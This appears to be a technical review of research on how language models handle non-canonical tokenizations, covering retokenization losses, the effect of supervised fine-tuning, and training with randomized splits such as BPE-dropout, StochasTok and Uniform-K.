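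### Finer splits and longer inputs

Accuracy generally falls as tokenizations get finer. Zheng and colleagues varied the fineness with BPE-dropout, which skips each merge with a fixed probability, using probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. When they grouped the results by length ratio, average retention fell as the ratio rose (p = 0.003). Jain and colleagues saw the same on programming problems when they raised the share of tokens they split again. In the 27-language study, accuracy fell in most languages as the splits got finer, most steeply for Llama. But Qwen3-8B kept nearly all of its accuracy in English even with very fine splits.

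A finer tokenization has more unfamiliar boundaries and is also longer, and either could lower performance. Ghosh and Jyothi tested tokenizations of equal length or up to 5% longer, and found an average loss of 2.8 points over 24 languages. The canonical scores in this test match those of Qwen3-8B, which lost about 6.5 points when the length was unrestricted, so less than half of the loss remained. These scores don't clearly support the paper's conclusion that most of the loss remains when the length hardly changes.

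This does not show that length caused the rest. A tokenization of nearly the same length usually keeps most of the original tokens, so the test reduces both the length and the number of unfamiliar boundaries. A better control would vary the length while keeping the number of changed boundaries fixed.

The losses in this test also varied a good deal between languages. The Hungarian score fell from 78.9% to 71.1%, and the Arabic score from 78.3% to 73.0%. The English score barely changed, from 88.0% to 87.9%, and the French score rose slightly.

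### Larger models

Within a model family, larger models usually keep more of their accuracy. Ghosh and Jyothi compared three sizes of Qwen3 on the short-answer tasks, with random tokenization:

| Model | MGSM, canonical | MGSM, relative drop | MLQA, canonical | MLQA, relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.3% | 21.1% | 47.6% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% | 19.9% | 58.1% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.3% | 16.2% | 65.3% | 10.8% |

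The mathematics results are more informative because the models do about equally well on canonical input, so the larger models' smaller losses cannot simply reflect a better grasp of the task. On multiple choice, the drop also shrank slightly from 8 to 14 billion parameters. The 4-billion-parameter model's results there are unusable because it often ignored the instruction to reply with a letter. It scored 25.9% on one test, about the level of guessing, and retokenization appeared to improve its score by more than a quarter.

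Size made a bigger difference for the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models that Yang and colleagues tested with character-level tokenization. But size does not make a model robust to every change in its input. *TokSuite* (2025) compares Llama-style models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on text that was itself altered. Average accuracy on the unaltered text rose with size from 78% to 93%, but robustness barely changed, apart from a modest improvement on noisy text.

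Comparisons between families are less consistent. In the 20-benchmark study, the most accurate model was also the most robust. Zheng and colleagues suggest that stronger models are more robust in general, but three models are weak evidence for that. In the multilingual study, Gemma-3-12B was more accurate than Qwen3-8B but lost more performance under character-level tokenization. On programming problems, Jain and colleagues found that stronger models generally stayed stronger after retokenization, but how much they lost depended on the family, and Qwen3-8B lost the least.

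### Short answers and multiple choice

The two benchmark studies differ on which kind of task loses more performance. In the English study, all three models had higher retention on short answers than on multiple choice. In the multilingual study, short answers had the larger average drop for all three models.

Guessing accounts for much of the disagreement. All four multiple-choice tasks in the multilingual study have four options, so the same correction applies. These are again new calculations from the published scores, for random tokenization, and they are approximate because they start from averages over all languages:

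| Model | Drop, short answer | Drop, multiple choice | Drop, multiple choice, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 23% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16% | 9% | 14% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 11% | 9% | 14% |

After the correction, multiple choice suffers more for Llama and Gemma, as in the English study, and Qwen3-8B is a narrow exception.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that longer answers may hold up better because models write canonical tokens even after a non-canonical prompt. A model writing a longer answer soon has some normal text of its own to work from, while a model that has to choose an option immediately does not. If this were the main factor, performance should hold up especially well on mathematics problems, where the model can write out several steps. But on MGSM, Llama lost 28% of its accuracy and Qwen3-8B lost 20%, while Gemma lost only 8%. Long calculations may also have a disadvantage,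 because a single misread number can make the answer wrong.

The choice of tasks probably also matters. The multilingual study has only two short-answer tasks, one of them mathematics. The English study has nine, including some on which retokenization made almost no difference. Even in the English study, Qwen lost 7% of its accuracy on school mathematics and only 2% on ARC-Challenge, the reverse of its average pattern.

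## What supervised instruction tuning changes

The 20-benchmark study and the multilingual study tested only finished models, so their results do not show which stage of training taught the models to answer non-canonically tokenized prompts. Zheng and colleagues gave the same prompts to versions of a model from before and after each stage. Base models mostly replied with nonsense, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) brought most of the improvement. Zheng and colleagues concluded that SFT changes how a model replies to an unusual tokenization, but not how well it understands one. There is good evidence that SFT improves the replies, but weaker evidence that it leaves understanding unchanged, because the two most direct tests of that claim are small and their results have other possible explanations.

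### Replies at each stage

Zheng and colleagues compared two model families, OLMo-2 and Tülu 3, at four stages of training. These were the base model, then the versions after SFT, preference tuning with DPO, and reinforcement learning. They prompted the models with the AlpacaEval instructions, all tokenized character by character. Base models have no chat template, so the researchers put "Question:" before each instruction and "Answer:" after it.

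They scored the replies in three ways:

- **Spelling** is the share of words in the reply that are among the 10,000 most common English words. One-letter words do not count, because base models sometimes repeat a single letter over and over.
- **Grammar** is one minus the number of mistakes per word, according to an automatic grammar checker. A reply with a spelling score below 0.5 gets a grammar score of zero.
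- **Win rate** is how often AlpacaEval's judge prefers the reply to one written after the canonical prompt. A model that lost nothing from retokenization would score about 50%.

The best base-model scores were 0.317 for spelling and 0.260 for grammar. Base-model replies were full of substitutions and repeated letters, such as "Yoou". After SFT, both families did far better on all three measures, and the later stages added less. Jain and colleagues also saw a particularly large improvement at SFT on programming problems, though results with canonical prompts also rose.

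A reply with poor spelling gets a grammar score of zero, so the spelling and grammar scores are not independent evidence. This rule also exaggerates the jump between stages, because a reply with half its words on the list could score 0.9 for grammar, while one with slightly fewer would score zero.

The same rule shows that base models sometimes pass the spelling threshold. No reply can score more than 1 for grammar, so an average of 0.260 means that at least 26% of that model's replies passed. The spelling scores are also slightly too low for every model, because names and rare words are not on the list. For example, one prompt asks for a canjeero recipe, and a good answer would lose points for naming the dish.

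The comparison covers two base models tuned in roughly the same way, because OLMo-2's post-training is based on the Tülu 3 recipe. It also uses a single set of prompts and only the most extreme tokenization. A base model might reply quite normally to a prompt with only a few split words, and the improvement from SFT would then be much smaller.

### Which part of fine-tuning matters

SFT differs from pretraining in several ways, any of which could be responsible. To find out which, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, several times, changing one part of the process each time. The training data, from Tülu 3, consists of instructions with specific constraints. One instruction asks for an analysis of the basketball player Candace Parker's defensive techniques, written as a sports commentary without the words "aggressive" or "blocking". After ordinary SFT on this data,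 the model's replies to character-level prompts had a spelling score of 0.786.

**Learning from the whole sequence.** In pretraining, a model learns to predict every token. In SFT, it normally learns to predict only the response. For a sequence of tokens t₁, t₂, and so on, training minimizes

loss = −Σ mᵢ log p(tᵢ | all earlier tokens),

where mᵢ is 0 for tokens in the instruction and 1 for tokens in the response. Perhaps a model replies fluently because it never practises writing the user's side of the conversation. Zheng and colleagues tested this by setting every mᵢ to 1, as in pretraining. The model still replied fluently, so this difference does not explain the effect.

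**A plain template.** Next they replaced the chat template's special tokens with the words "Question:" and "Answer:", in both training and testing. This also made little difference. In the comparison of stages, only the base models received prompts in this plain format, but this result means the format alone probably did not cause their poor replies.

**No template.** When the instruction ran straight into the response with nothing to separate them, the spelling score fell to 0.0698.

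Finally, they kept the chat template but discarded the instructions. They split each response, putting the beginning in the user's turn and the rest in the model's turn. The test prompts also put the start of an answer in the user's turn, such as "Sure, here's a recipe for Kubdari", and the model had to continue it. Spelling fell to 0.181 and grammar to 0.158.

| Training | Marker between the turns | Response answers an instruction | Replies to character-level prompts |
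|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | yes | yes | fluent (spelling 0.786) |
| Loss on the whole sequence | yes | yes | fluent |
| Plain template | yes | yes | fluent |
| No template | no | yes | nonsense (spelling 0.0698) |
| No real instruction | yes | no | mostly nonsense (spelling 0.181) |

The model replied fluently only when its training data had both a marker between the turns and a real change of speaker at the marker. In ordinary SFT data, the response answers the instruction rather than continuing it. The response is usually in a different style, and it is well written even if the instruction is not. The marker shows where this change happens. Without a marker, the model has to infer where the user's text ends, and its first word directly follows a long run of unusual tokens. If both turns come from one continuous text, the model learns to continue in the same style after the marker.

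This interpretation fits the results well, but two of the variants were also tested differently. The model trained without real instructions had to continue a character-level text, while the others had to answer one. Continuing such a text fluently may be harder. Testing each model on both kinds of prompt would separate the effect of the training data from the effect of the test. The model trained without a template also received test prompts with nothing to mark their end.

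The experiment was also small, using one model of a billion parameters and one dataset. Its win rates cannot be compared with those for the different stages of training, because here the judge compared each reply with one from the ordinary SFT model, which had also received a character-level prompt. A win rate of 50% therefore means that the replies were as good as those from ordinary SFT, not that retokenization caused no loss.

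### Imitating the prompt or answering it

Zheng and colleagues propose that both base and tuned models understand split words but treat them as misspelled. A base model continues the text it is given, so after a prompt that seems full of mistakes, it writes more mistakes. A tuned model has learned to give a clean answer whatever the prompt looks like.

They do not explain why a model would connect splitting with misspelling, but it likely learns to during pretraining. In ordinary text, *the* is a single token, but if someone types *thhe*, the tokenizer has to use smaller pieces. A common word in pieces is therefore a fairly reliable sign of a typo, and a page with many typos will probably have more further down. A model that predicts text well should learn both patterns.

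The proposal also fits the broader idea that later training in alignment mostly changes the style of a model's output. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tested this idea by adding only the superficial part of an aligned model's training, roughly its changed choice of words, to a base model. The base model then matched the aligned model on safety and toxicity, but not on mathematics or truthfulness questions. SFT could therefore greatly change a model's style and also change something deeper.

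### What base models understand

In the first test of the proposal, a model has to repeat a common English word that has been split into characters. The prompt contains the instruction "Repeat each word directly, while correcting any typos", one example, and then the split word. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B repeated 90.8% of the words correctly and the tuned version 92.0%. The test has 500 words, so the difference is only six words, which could easily be chance.

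The two models perform about equally well, but the test may not measure understanding. A model could produce the right text by copying the characters one at a time, without recognizing the word. Asking for a synonym or a translation would rule out copying.

Better evidence comes from the experiments by Steger and colleagues, because their 8-billion-parameter Llama model was the base version of Llama 3.1. They also tested it on questions with a tokenization drawn at random from all the possible ones, again with ten canonical examples and no need to write an answer. The table compares its losses with those of the tuned version in Zheng and colleagues' tests, where the model had to write its choice:

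| Benchmark | Base model, choosing by probability | Tuned model, writing its choice |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 6.8 points | 12.6 points |
| COPA | 7.4 points | 9.6 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.3 points | 11.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 4.6 points | 14.2 points |
| PIQA | 1.9 points | 12.6 points |

The base model's ARC-Easy score fell from 78.1% to 71.3% when the questions were split, still far above the 25% expected from guessing. It must have been able to process most of the split questions, even without training to follow instructions.

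The table does not show that SFT makes models worse, because the base model had examples to learn from and its answer options kept their canonical tokenization. In PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks, a model can sometimes pick the sensible option without the question, which may be why the loss there is so small. Running the same test on both versions of the model would show whether SFT changes understanding, but neither study did this.

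An older study compared models before and after instruction tuning without asking them to write anything. *Bring Your Own Data! Self-Supervised Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) forced a token boundary after every fifth character of a text and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of predicted probabilities and M is their average, then

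JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M),

where KL(P ‖ M) is the average of log(P/M), weighted by P. The result is zero if the predictions are identical, and larger the more they differ.

Models with more pretraining were generally less sensitive to the new boundaries, but instruction tuning had no consistent effect. Its effect varied even among three sizes of Dolly, a family tuned on a single dataset. The later finding that robustness arises during SFT does not necessarily contradict this, because the two studies measured different things. If SFT mainly teaches a model to answer in clean text, its replies could improve a great deal while its predictions remained just as sensitive to tokenization. The 2023 result is therefore compatible with Zheng and colleagues' proposal, but it may not apply to models like OLMo-2, because the models tested were much weaker than current ones and their instruction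 tuning was much simpler.

### Whether split words look misspelled

The proposal also requires models to mistake split words for misspelled ones. Zheng and colleagues tested this by asking Llama-3.1-8B which of two options contained a misspelling. One option was a correctly spelled word split into characters, such as *farmer*. The other was the same word with one letter added, removed or changed, such as *farme*, in its canonical tokenization. The prompt included ten solved examples before the question. The base model chose correctly 48.2% of the time and the tuned model 55.8%, and they describe both results as random.

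That description is right for the base model but doubtful for the tuned one. If each of the 500 words appeared once, the tuned model got 279 right, and guessing would score that high only about once in 200 attempts. The tuned model may therefore have a weak ability to tell a split word from a misspelled one. This could come from a better grasp of the task, but it is slight evidence that tuning changes more than the style of the reply.

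A score near 50% is also hard to interpret. Both options may look misspelled to the model, as the proposal says, but a model that could not do the task at all would get the same score, as would one that always answered "A" if the correct answers were evenly divided. A useful control would offer a correct word and a misspelled word, both with canonical tokenization. If the model did well on that and fell to 50% only when the correct word was split, the splitting would have to be the cause.

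A score well below 50% would have been stronger evidence for the proposal. *Farmer* split into six pieces is further from normal text than *farme* is, so we might expect a model that relied on unusual splits to find mistakes to choose the correctly spelled word as the mistake most of the time, but neither model did.

If a tuned model treats split words as misspelled ones, similar amounts of splitting and misspelling should do similar damage. Jain and colleagues gave the finished OLMo-2 7B model programming problems with either random tokenizations or typos. The model solved more problems with typos than with random tokenizations, regardless of how many attempts it had. This suggests that the model does not treat split words as just another kind of typo. However, the typos affected only the problem descriptions, and the retokenized prompts were longer on average, so random tokenization may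 have altered the prompts more than the typos did.

This explanation must also account for how a model could correct so many apparent mistakes at once. People often work out a misspelled word from the words around it. But *weird re tokenization symmetries and compression research* points out that models still understand a text when every word has been retokenized, which leaves no normally tokenized words to rely on. A model that treats the whole prompt as misspelled must therefore recover many of the words from their letters. That is plausible, given what models learn about spelling, but it differs from the usual way of correcting an occasional typo.

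### Another explanation for the nonsense

The base model's reply about hosting guests has doubled letters, extra letters and repeated phrases, as in "I aam glade tio hear tio hear" and "tio keeep tio keeep". People rarely make so many of these mistakes, so the errors do not look much like ordinary typos.

The base model might be imitating the tokenization rather than the supposed misspellings. After hundreds of single-character tokens, the most natural continuation may be more of them. The model has had almost no training in writing that way, so it could easily lose its place in a word and write a letter twice. If so, SFT would help by teaching the model to return to normal tokens at the start of its turn.

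Both explanations are about imitation and account for the importance of the marker between turns, but they differ on which tokens the base model writes. If it is imitating misspellings, it should mostly write misspelled words in their canonical tokenization, whereas if it is imitating the tokenization, it should write many single-character tokens, even in words it spells correctly. The reply about guests is printed as plain text, which does not show the token boundaries. Recording the sampled tokens would be an easy way to tell the explanations apart.

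If a base model readily writes single-character tokens after a character-level prompt, it has much more writer invariance than its behaviour on normal text suggests, and SFT would remove some of it.

### Fluent replies and correct answers

Spelling and grammar scores do not depend on what the reply is about, so a model that answered every prompt with the same well-written paragraph would do well on both. Of the three measures, only win rate depends on relevance, and even there a fluent answer with a factual mistake may beat a dull but accurate one.

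With character-level prompts, the finished OLMo-2 model kept more of its fluency than its correctness. Its win rate on AlpacaEval was 38.7%, where 50% would mean no loss, so its replies were still fairly often as good as its normal ones. But its score on school mathematics fell from 73.9% to 38.1%, and its score on ARC-Easy fell from 85.4% to 36.4%, not far above chance. After every stage of tuning, the model still misread many of the prompts or could not use what it had read.

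The finding that robustness arises during SFT therefore applies to the ability to write a sensible reply. It does not establish that SFT makes a model reader-invariant. If the proposal about misspellings is correct, tuned models are not invariant, because they treat the two tokenizations as different kinds of text and have only learned to reply sensibly to both. Ghosh and Jyothi, who found much larger losses in some other languages than in English, describe the link between post-training and robustness as a hypothesis.

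Treating a prompt as misspelled can also make a model follow it less well. *How Important is ‘Perfect’ English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) added various errors to translation instructions for six models and found that spelling errors did the most damage. The translations were often no worse, but the models followed the instructions less well. If tuned models handle split words in a similar way, they might follow the details of an instruction less well before the general quality of their replies drops, and a test of fluency would miss this.

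### What would count against the explanation

Zheng and colleagues' proposal makes several predictions that would be cheap to test on open models.

If SFT leaves understanding unchanged, a base model and its SFT version should keep about the same share of their accuracy on split questions when neither has to write an answer. Steger and colleagues' method would be a good way to test this, using the same canonical examples and split questions for both versions. A clearly higher share after SFT would mean that tuning also improves understanding. It would be important to correct for guessing, because the SFT version would probably start from a higher score.

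If base models write nonsense because the prompt seems misspelled, real misspellings should have the same effect. Researchers could test this by giving a base model AlpacaEval prompts with enough typos to split them into about as many tokens as the retokenized versions. If the model answered in normal English, apparent misspellings could not be the reason for its nonsense.

Imitation should also be easy to redirect without training. A researcher could show a base model several character-level questions, each with a fluent canonical answer, and then ask a new character-level question. The examples would show that a canonical answer follows a character-level question, which is what SFT supposedly teaches. If the base model still replied with nonsense, SFT would have to teach more than a habit of answering in canonical text.

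## Fine-tuning on one tokenization or on many

Instruction tuning teaches models to reply fluently to split prompts, even though its training data is canonical. Developers often fine-tune a model again for one task, normally on canonical text with much less variety. The model could then come to rely on the particular tokens in that data and get worse at reading other tokenizations.

Two studies from 2026 each fine-tuned some copies of a model on canonically tokenized text and other copies on varied tokenizations of the same text. Steger and colleagues found a large difference between the two groups on a spelling task, and Ghosh and Jyothi found a small one on science questions. Neither study shows that canonical fine-tuning made a model less accurate on non-canonical input than it was before fine-tuning.

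### Origins in machine translation

Training on many tokenizations began with translation models. In *Subword Regularization*, Kudo (2018) noted that these models handle different tokenizations of a sentence as completely different inputs. For example, the model receives "Hello World" as the token numbers 13586, 137 and 255 if the sentence is split into *Hell*, *o* and *world*, but as 320, 7363 and 255 if it is split into *H*, *ello* and *world*.

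Kudo's solution was to draw a new tokenization of each sentence every time the model trained on it. For a sentence X and its translation Y, training maximizes

the average of log P(y | x), over random tokenizations x of X and y of Y,

instead of log P(y | x) for one fixed pair. Scores rose by one to two points for nearly all language pairs on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. The method helped more with text unlike the training data. On patents, an English–German model went from 15.6 to 25.8.

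Kudo had to replace BPE with another kind of tokenizer, because BPE produces only one tokenization. *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) keeps BPE but skips some of its merges at random during training, usually 10% of them. In the paper's example, *unrelated* is normally one token, but with skipped merges it sometimes becomes *un-rel-ated* or *un-relat-ed*. This improved translations by up to 2.3 BLEU points over ordinary BPE.

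The benefit shrank as the training data grew, but less so for misspelled input. With 16 million English–French sentence pairs, BPE-dropout added 0.45 points on clean text and 1.71 on text with typos. The models had never trained on typos, so practice with split words seems to carry over to misspelled ones. However, models trained with very high dropout, which splits text into nearly single characters, could not translate canonically tokenized text at all. A model can evidently come to depend on an unusual tokenization, just as it can on the canonical one.

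BPE-dropout also produces less variety than it seems to. In *Distributional Properties of Subword Regularization*, Cognetta, Zouhar and Okazaki (2024) sampled tokenizations of the word *tokenization* with 10% dropout, and 97.77% of the samples were the canonical *to*, *ken*, *ization*. They also tried keeping most words canonical and sampling uniformly from all possible tokenizations of the rest. In English–German translation, the BLEU score was 28.4 with ordinary BPE, 29.4 with dropout and 30.2 with uniform sampling. Kudo had found that uniform sampling hurt translation, but had applied it to whole sentences, which leaves very little canonical text to learn from.

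### Ways to choose a random tokenization

*StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simpler method that works with any tokenizer. It starts from the canonical tokens, picks one at random and replaces it with two smaller tokens that spell the same text. If no such pair exists, it leaves the token unchanged. It repeats this a set number of times. The dose is the number of attempts per canonical token, so at a dose of 0.1, a text of 100 canonical tokens gets ten attempts.

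Steger and colleagues found two problems with this method, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a vocabulary contains the single letters and the tokens *hu*, *ug*, *gs*, *hug* and *hugs*. The word *hugs* has three tokenizations with three pieces. StochasTok needs two successful splits to reach any of them, and it does not reach them equally often:

| Tokenization | Routes from *hugs* | Probability with StochasTok | Probability with even sampling |
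|---|---|---|---|
| hu, g, s | through *hu* + *gs* or *hug* + *s* | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| h, u, gs | through *hu* + *gs* | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| h, ug, s | through *hug* + *s* | 1/6 | 1/3 |

StochasTok is biased in that it produces *h*, *ug*, *s* least often. Only one sequence of splits leads there, and in that sequence *hug* can also split into *hu* and *g*.

If we remove *hug* from the vocabulary, StochasTok can never produce *h*, *ug*, *s*, even though all three are still tokens. It would first have to produce *hug* or *ugs*, and neither is a token. In statistical terms, the tokenization is outside the method's support. The same happens with real vocabularies. In an example from Steger and colleagues, StochasTok can't split *revolution* into *re*, *vol*, *ution* because neither *revol* nor *volution* is a token.

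They propose two alternatives:

- **StochasTok-uni** first decides how many splits each canonical token gets, with the same probabilities as StochasTok. It then chooses evenly among all the tokenizations of that token with that many splits, so each row of the table has a probability of one third.
- **Uniform-K** chooses evenly among all tokenizations of the whole text at a fixed edit distance *K* from the canonical one, which is roughly the number of new tokens. It can also move boundaries between canonical tokens. If *bugs* is canonically *bug*, *s*, for example, Uniform-K can produce *b*, *u*, *gs*, where the last token spans the old boundary.

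They also tested a method they call Uniform, which samples all possible tokenizations with equal probability, without fixing the number of splits. It produces much finer tokenizations, since most possible tokenizations have many pieces.

### Results on a spelling task

The main experiment used the base version of Llama-3.2-1B and the Language Game, Sims and colleagues' set of questions about letters. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 10,000 questions, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. For the varied versions, they drew ten tokenizations of each question. They then tested every version on canonical questions and on questions with a tokenization drawn evenly from all the possible ones:

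| Tokenization in training | Dose | Accuracy, canonical | Change with random tokenization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | none | 94.0% | −29.8 points |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8% | −11.7 |
| StochasTok | 0.5 | 94.8% | −0.5 |
| StochasTok-uni | 0.1 | 94.8% | −8.8 |
| StochasTok-uni | 0.5 | 93.6% | −0.1 |
| Uniform-K | 0.1 | 93.8% | −4.8 |
| Uniform-K | 0.5 | 96.2% | −0.6 |
| Uniform-K | 1 | 94.8% | +2.8 |
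| Uniform | none set | 92.8% | +6 |

At a dose of 0.5, about one attempted split for every two tokens, all three methods nearly eliminated the loss. Accuracy on canonical questions fell little or not at all. GPT-2 XL, Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma-3-1B also became more robust with varied training.

With four options per question, guessing would score 25%. The canonically tuned model had just learned the task almost perfectly, but it scored only 64.2% on random tokenizations, keeping about 57% of its original margin over guessing.

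The gains at the bottom of the table are probably due to the task being about letters, since a finer tokenization shows the model more of them. Other tasks don't benefit from this, so a model trained on varied tokenizations may well lose some accuracy on them.

BPE-dropout helped too, but it is hard to control how many splits it makes. On one sentence, a 10% chance of skipping each merge gave an average of 0.75 splits, and a 50% chance gave 22.4. The number also varied a lot from sample to sample.

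### Worst-case tokenizations

Testing on random tokenizations measures a model's average performance, but some tokenizations are much worse than others. Steger and colleagues also tested the models on tokenizations selected to make them answer incorrectly. The canonically tuned model's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 6.1%, well below chance. The model trained with Uniform-K did much better, at 69.6%, but that is still a drop of about 25 points, even though Uniform-K had removed the average drop on random tokenizations.

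Separate experiments addressed StochasTok's two weaknesses, its limited range of tokenizations and its bias toward some of them, to find out why the alternatives made models more robust. Allowing three-way splits widened the range but left a bias, and the model became more robust in the harder worst-case tests. Removing the bias without widening the range made no significant difference. Seeing a wide range of tokenizations seems to matter more than seeing them equally often.

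The paper also derives a limit on how much a change of tokenization can alter the output of a transformer with one layer:

γ = √2 · ‖W‖ · (d / (d − 1))² · C₁C₂ · √k.

Here *k* is the largest edit distance allowed, *W* is the embedding matrix, *d* is the length of an embedding, and C₁ and C₂ depend on the weights in the rest of the model. The limit grows with the square root of *k*, so quadrupling the edit distance doubles it. This is because replacing one token moves one column of the input by at most √2‖W‖, and changes in *k* separate columns combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is at most √2‖W‖√k. The remaining factors limit how much the layer can magnify that change.

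The derivation has a gap because it treats a new tokenization as a set of replacements that leave the other tokens in place. Splitting a token lengthens the sequence and shifts every later token, so far more than *k* columns can change.

The paper's experiments are much better evidence for varied training than its theorem is. Even if the formula held, it would not show that varied training helps, because it applies to any weights, however the model learned them. Varied training would lower the limit only if it made the weights in the formula smaller, and the paper does not compare those weights.

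### Whether canonical fine-tuning caused the loss

According to the paper's abstract, random tokenization reduces the accuracy of a canonically trained model by 29.8%. This doesn't show whether canonical fine-tuning harmed the model, because the paper doesn't report Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy before fine-tuning. Suppose the original model scored 50% on canonical questions and 40% on random tokenizations. Canonical fine-tuning would then have improved both scores, by 44 and 24 points, while tripling the gap between them from 10 points to 30. If the original model had instead scored 70% on random tokenizations, fine-tuning would have lowered that score.

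The experiment shows that fine-tuning on varied tokenizations produces a much more robust model on this task than fine-tuning on canonical ones. Because it only compares training recipes, it doesn't establish whether canonical fine-tuning erodes existing robustness.

The only measurement taken both before and after fine-tuning compares the model's hidden states for different tokenizations of the same word. Fine-tuning on varied tokenizations brought these hidden states closer together, especially in the deeper layers, but fine-tuning on canonical tokenization did not. This looks more like a missed improvement than damage, although hidden states for single words may not predict accuracy on whole questions.

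Canonical fine-tuning could plausibly widen the gap without damaging anything. The Language Game uses only the 1,000 most common English words, so after thousands of questions a model could learn facts about individual tokens, such as that the token for *baby* has two *b*s. Those facts would help less when the word is split into *ba* and *by*. Testing the model on words absent from training would show how much of its canonical accuracy comes from such facts.

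A skill learned in one tokenization can fail to carry over to another. Sims and colleagues trained small models to add numbers up to 1,000, using a different tokenization for each model. The model trained on single digits soon got nearly every sum right in that form, but almost none when the digits were grouped. The model trained with StochasTok got nearly every sum right in all four tokenizations tested.

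### Random splits during pretraining

Developers could also introduce varied tokenizations much earlier. Sims and colleagues pretrained a 50-million-parameter model using StochasTok at a dose of 0.1. The model did about as well as a canonically pretrained one on standard language tests, and much better on the Language Game after canonical fine-tuning. They got a similar benefit by training GPT-2 for 7,000 more steps on randomly split text.

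Higher doses have a cost. Steger and colleagues pretrained the same small model at a dose of 0.5 and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

| Pretraining | Perplexity, canonical text | Perplexity, text split at a dose of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 29.8 | 474.7 |
| StochasTok, dose 0.5 | 53.1 | 30.3 |

The rise from 29.8 to 53.1 means that the model pretrained on random splits gave the correct canonical token, on average, about 56% of the probability that the canonically pretrained model gave it. The model had learned that a word may continue in several tokenizations, so it had to divide the probability among them. The rise therefore does not necessarily mean that it understood the text less well. Pretraining on random splits increases writer invariance as well as reader invariance.

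Pretraining with random splits had mixed effects on accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. On ARC-Easy, it lowered the canonical score from 37.8% to 33.0% and raised the score on split questions from 27.2% to 31.2%. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the canonical score fell by less than two points and the split score rose from 69.0% to 80.4%. Some of the drop in canonical scores may come from the scoring method, which uses only the probability of the answer's canonical tokenization.

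Sims and colleagues also show examples of how the models continue the same prompt when it is tokenized differently. After "The chef sighed and put the", the StochasTok model wrote "dish on the table" for five of the six tokenizations. For the sixth, its continuation began with *moustache*, written as the three tokens *m*, *oust* and *ache*, so it had learned to write non-canonical tokens. The canonically pretrained model gave a different continuation nearly every time, such as "au, and then he turned".

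Another of its continuations may help explain why base models reply to split prompts with nonsense. The prompt ended in "they found", split into *th*, *ey*, *fo*, *un*, *d*, and the model repeated these words in the same pieces, spelled correctly. We would expect this if base models imitate the unusual tokens rather than misspellings they wrongly infer from them, though a single example from a very small model is weak evidence.

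The fine-tuning data still mattered after pretraining on random splits. When Steger and colleagues fine-tuned such a model on canonically tokenized Language Game questions, it lost accuracy as they split the test questions more finely. Adding random splits to the fine-tuning data made it much more robust. The accuracy loss is the closest the paper comes to showing that fine-tuning erodes robustness, because the model had handled split text well before it was fine-tuned. But it had done so on other tests, and the Language Game's letter questions may simply be harder to read when split.

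Fine-tuning also has an advantage over pretraining, because a developer can split the question into unusual tokens while keeping the answer's tokenization canonical. This trains the model to process unusual tokens without training it to generate them.

### Random splits in examples

Steger and colleagues also tried to improve robustness without any training. They gave the base version of Llama-3.1-8B ten solved examples before each question, and compared canonical examples with ones tokenized by the Uniform method:

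| Benchmark | Canonical question, canonical examples | Canonical question, random examples | Random question, canonical examples | Random question, random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language Game | 83.9% | 85.0% | 70.3% | 81.7% |
| ARC-Easy | 78.1% | 77.6% | 71.3% | 75.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.3% | 62.3% | 63.0% | 63.8% |
| SocialIQA | 52.4% | 51.4% | 45.1% | 49.8% |

Randomly tokenized examples raised scores on randomly tokenized questions in all four benchmarks, but on CommonsenseQA the gain was less than one point, and the score on canonically tokenized questions fell by six points. In a worst-case test on the Language Game with five examples, accuracy was 18.8% with canonically tokenized examples and 50.4% with examples tokenized by StochasTok.

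Ten examples can hardly teach a model to put words back together, so the model must already have had at least part of that ability, and the examples helped it use the ability better. On ARC-Easy, they recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. Some of the accuracy that models lose under retokenization therefore reflects how they respond to an unusual context rather than an inability to read the words.

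### Science questions in many languages

Ghosh and Jyothi measured their model before fine-tuning it. They used Qwen3-8B, which was already instruction-tuned, and trained it with LoRA on 1,116 English science questions from the ARC dataset. They tested it on ARC questions in many languages.

The training sets contained between one and 30 copies of each question. In the canonical sets, all copies were identical. The most successful varied sets consisted of groups of ten: one canonical copy, one character-level copy and eight random ones, with length ratios spread evenly between 1 and 3.

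| Training data | Accuracy, canonical | Accuracy, random | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 78.3% | 71.8% | 8.5% |
| Canonical, 1 copy | 79.2% | 72.3% | 9.0% |
| Canonical, 10 copies | 81.1% | 73.6% | 9.4% |
| Canonical, 30 copies | 81.2% | 73.7% | 9.4% |
| Length-balanced, 10 copies | 81.1% | 73.8% | 9.1% |
| Length-balanced, 30 copies | 81.8% | 74.8% | 8.6% |

Canonical fine-tuning increased the relative drop, which Ghosh and Jyothi describe as reduced robustness. But accuracy on random tokenizations also rose, by 1.8 points with ten copies. The relative drop grew because accuracy on canonical tokenizations improved more. Someone who only cares about accuracy on randomly tokenized questions would prefer the fine-tuned model to the original.

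Fine-tuning on the best varied set raised Qwen3's accuracy by 3.5 points on canonical tokenizations and 3.0 points on random ones, while the relative drop between them stayed about the same. The training therefore mainly preserved the robustness that Qwen3 already had. Correcting for guessing leads to the same conclusion. Based on the averages in the table, random tokenization removes about 12% of the model's margin over guessing before fine-tuning, 13% after training on ten canonical copies, and 12% after training on 30 varied ones.

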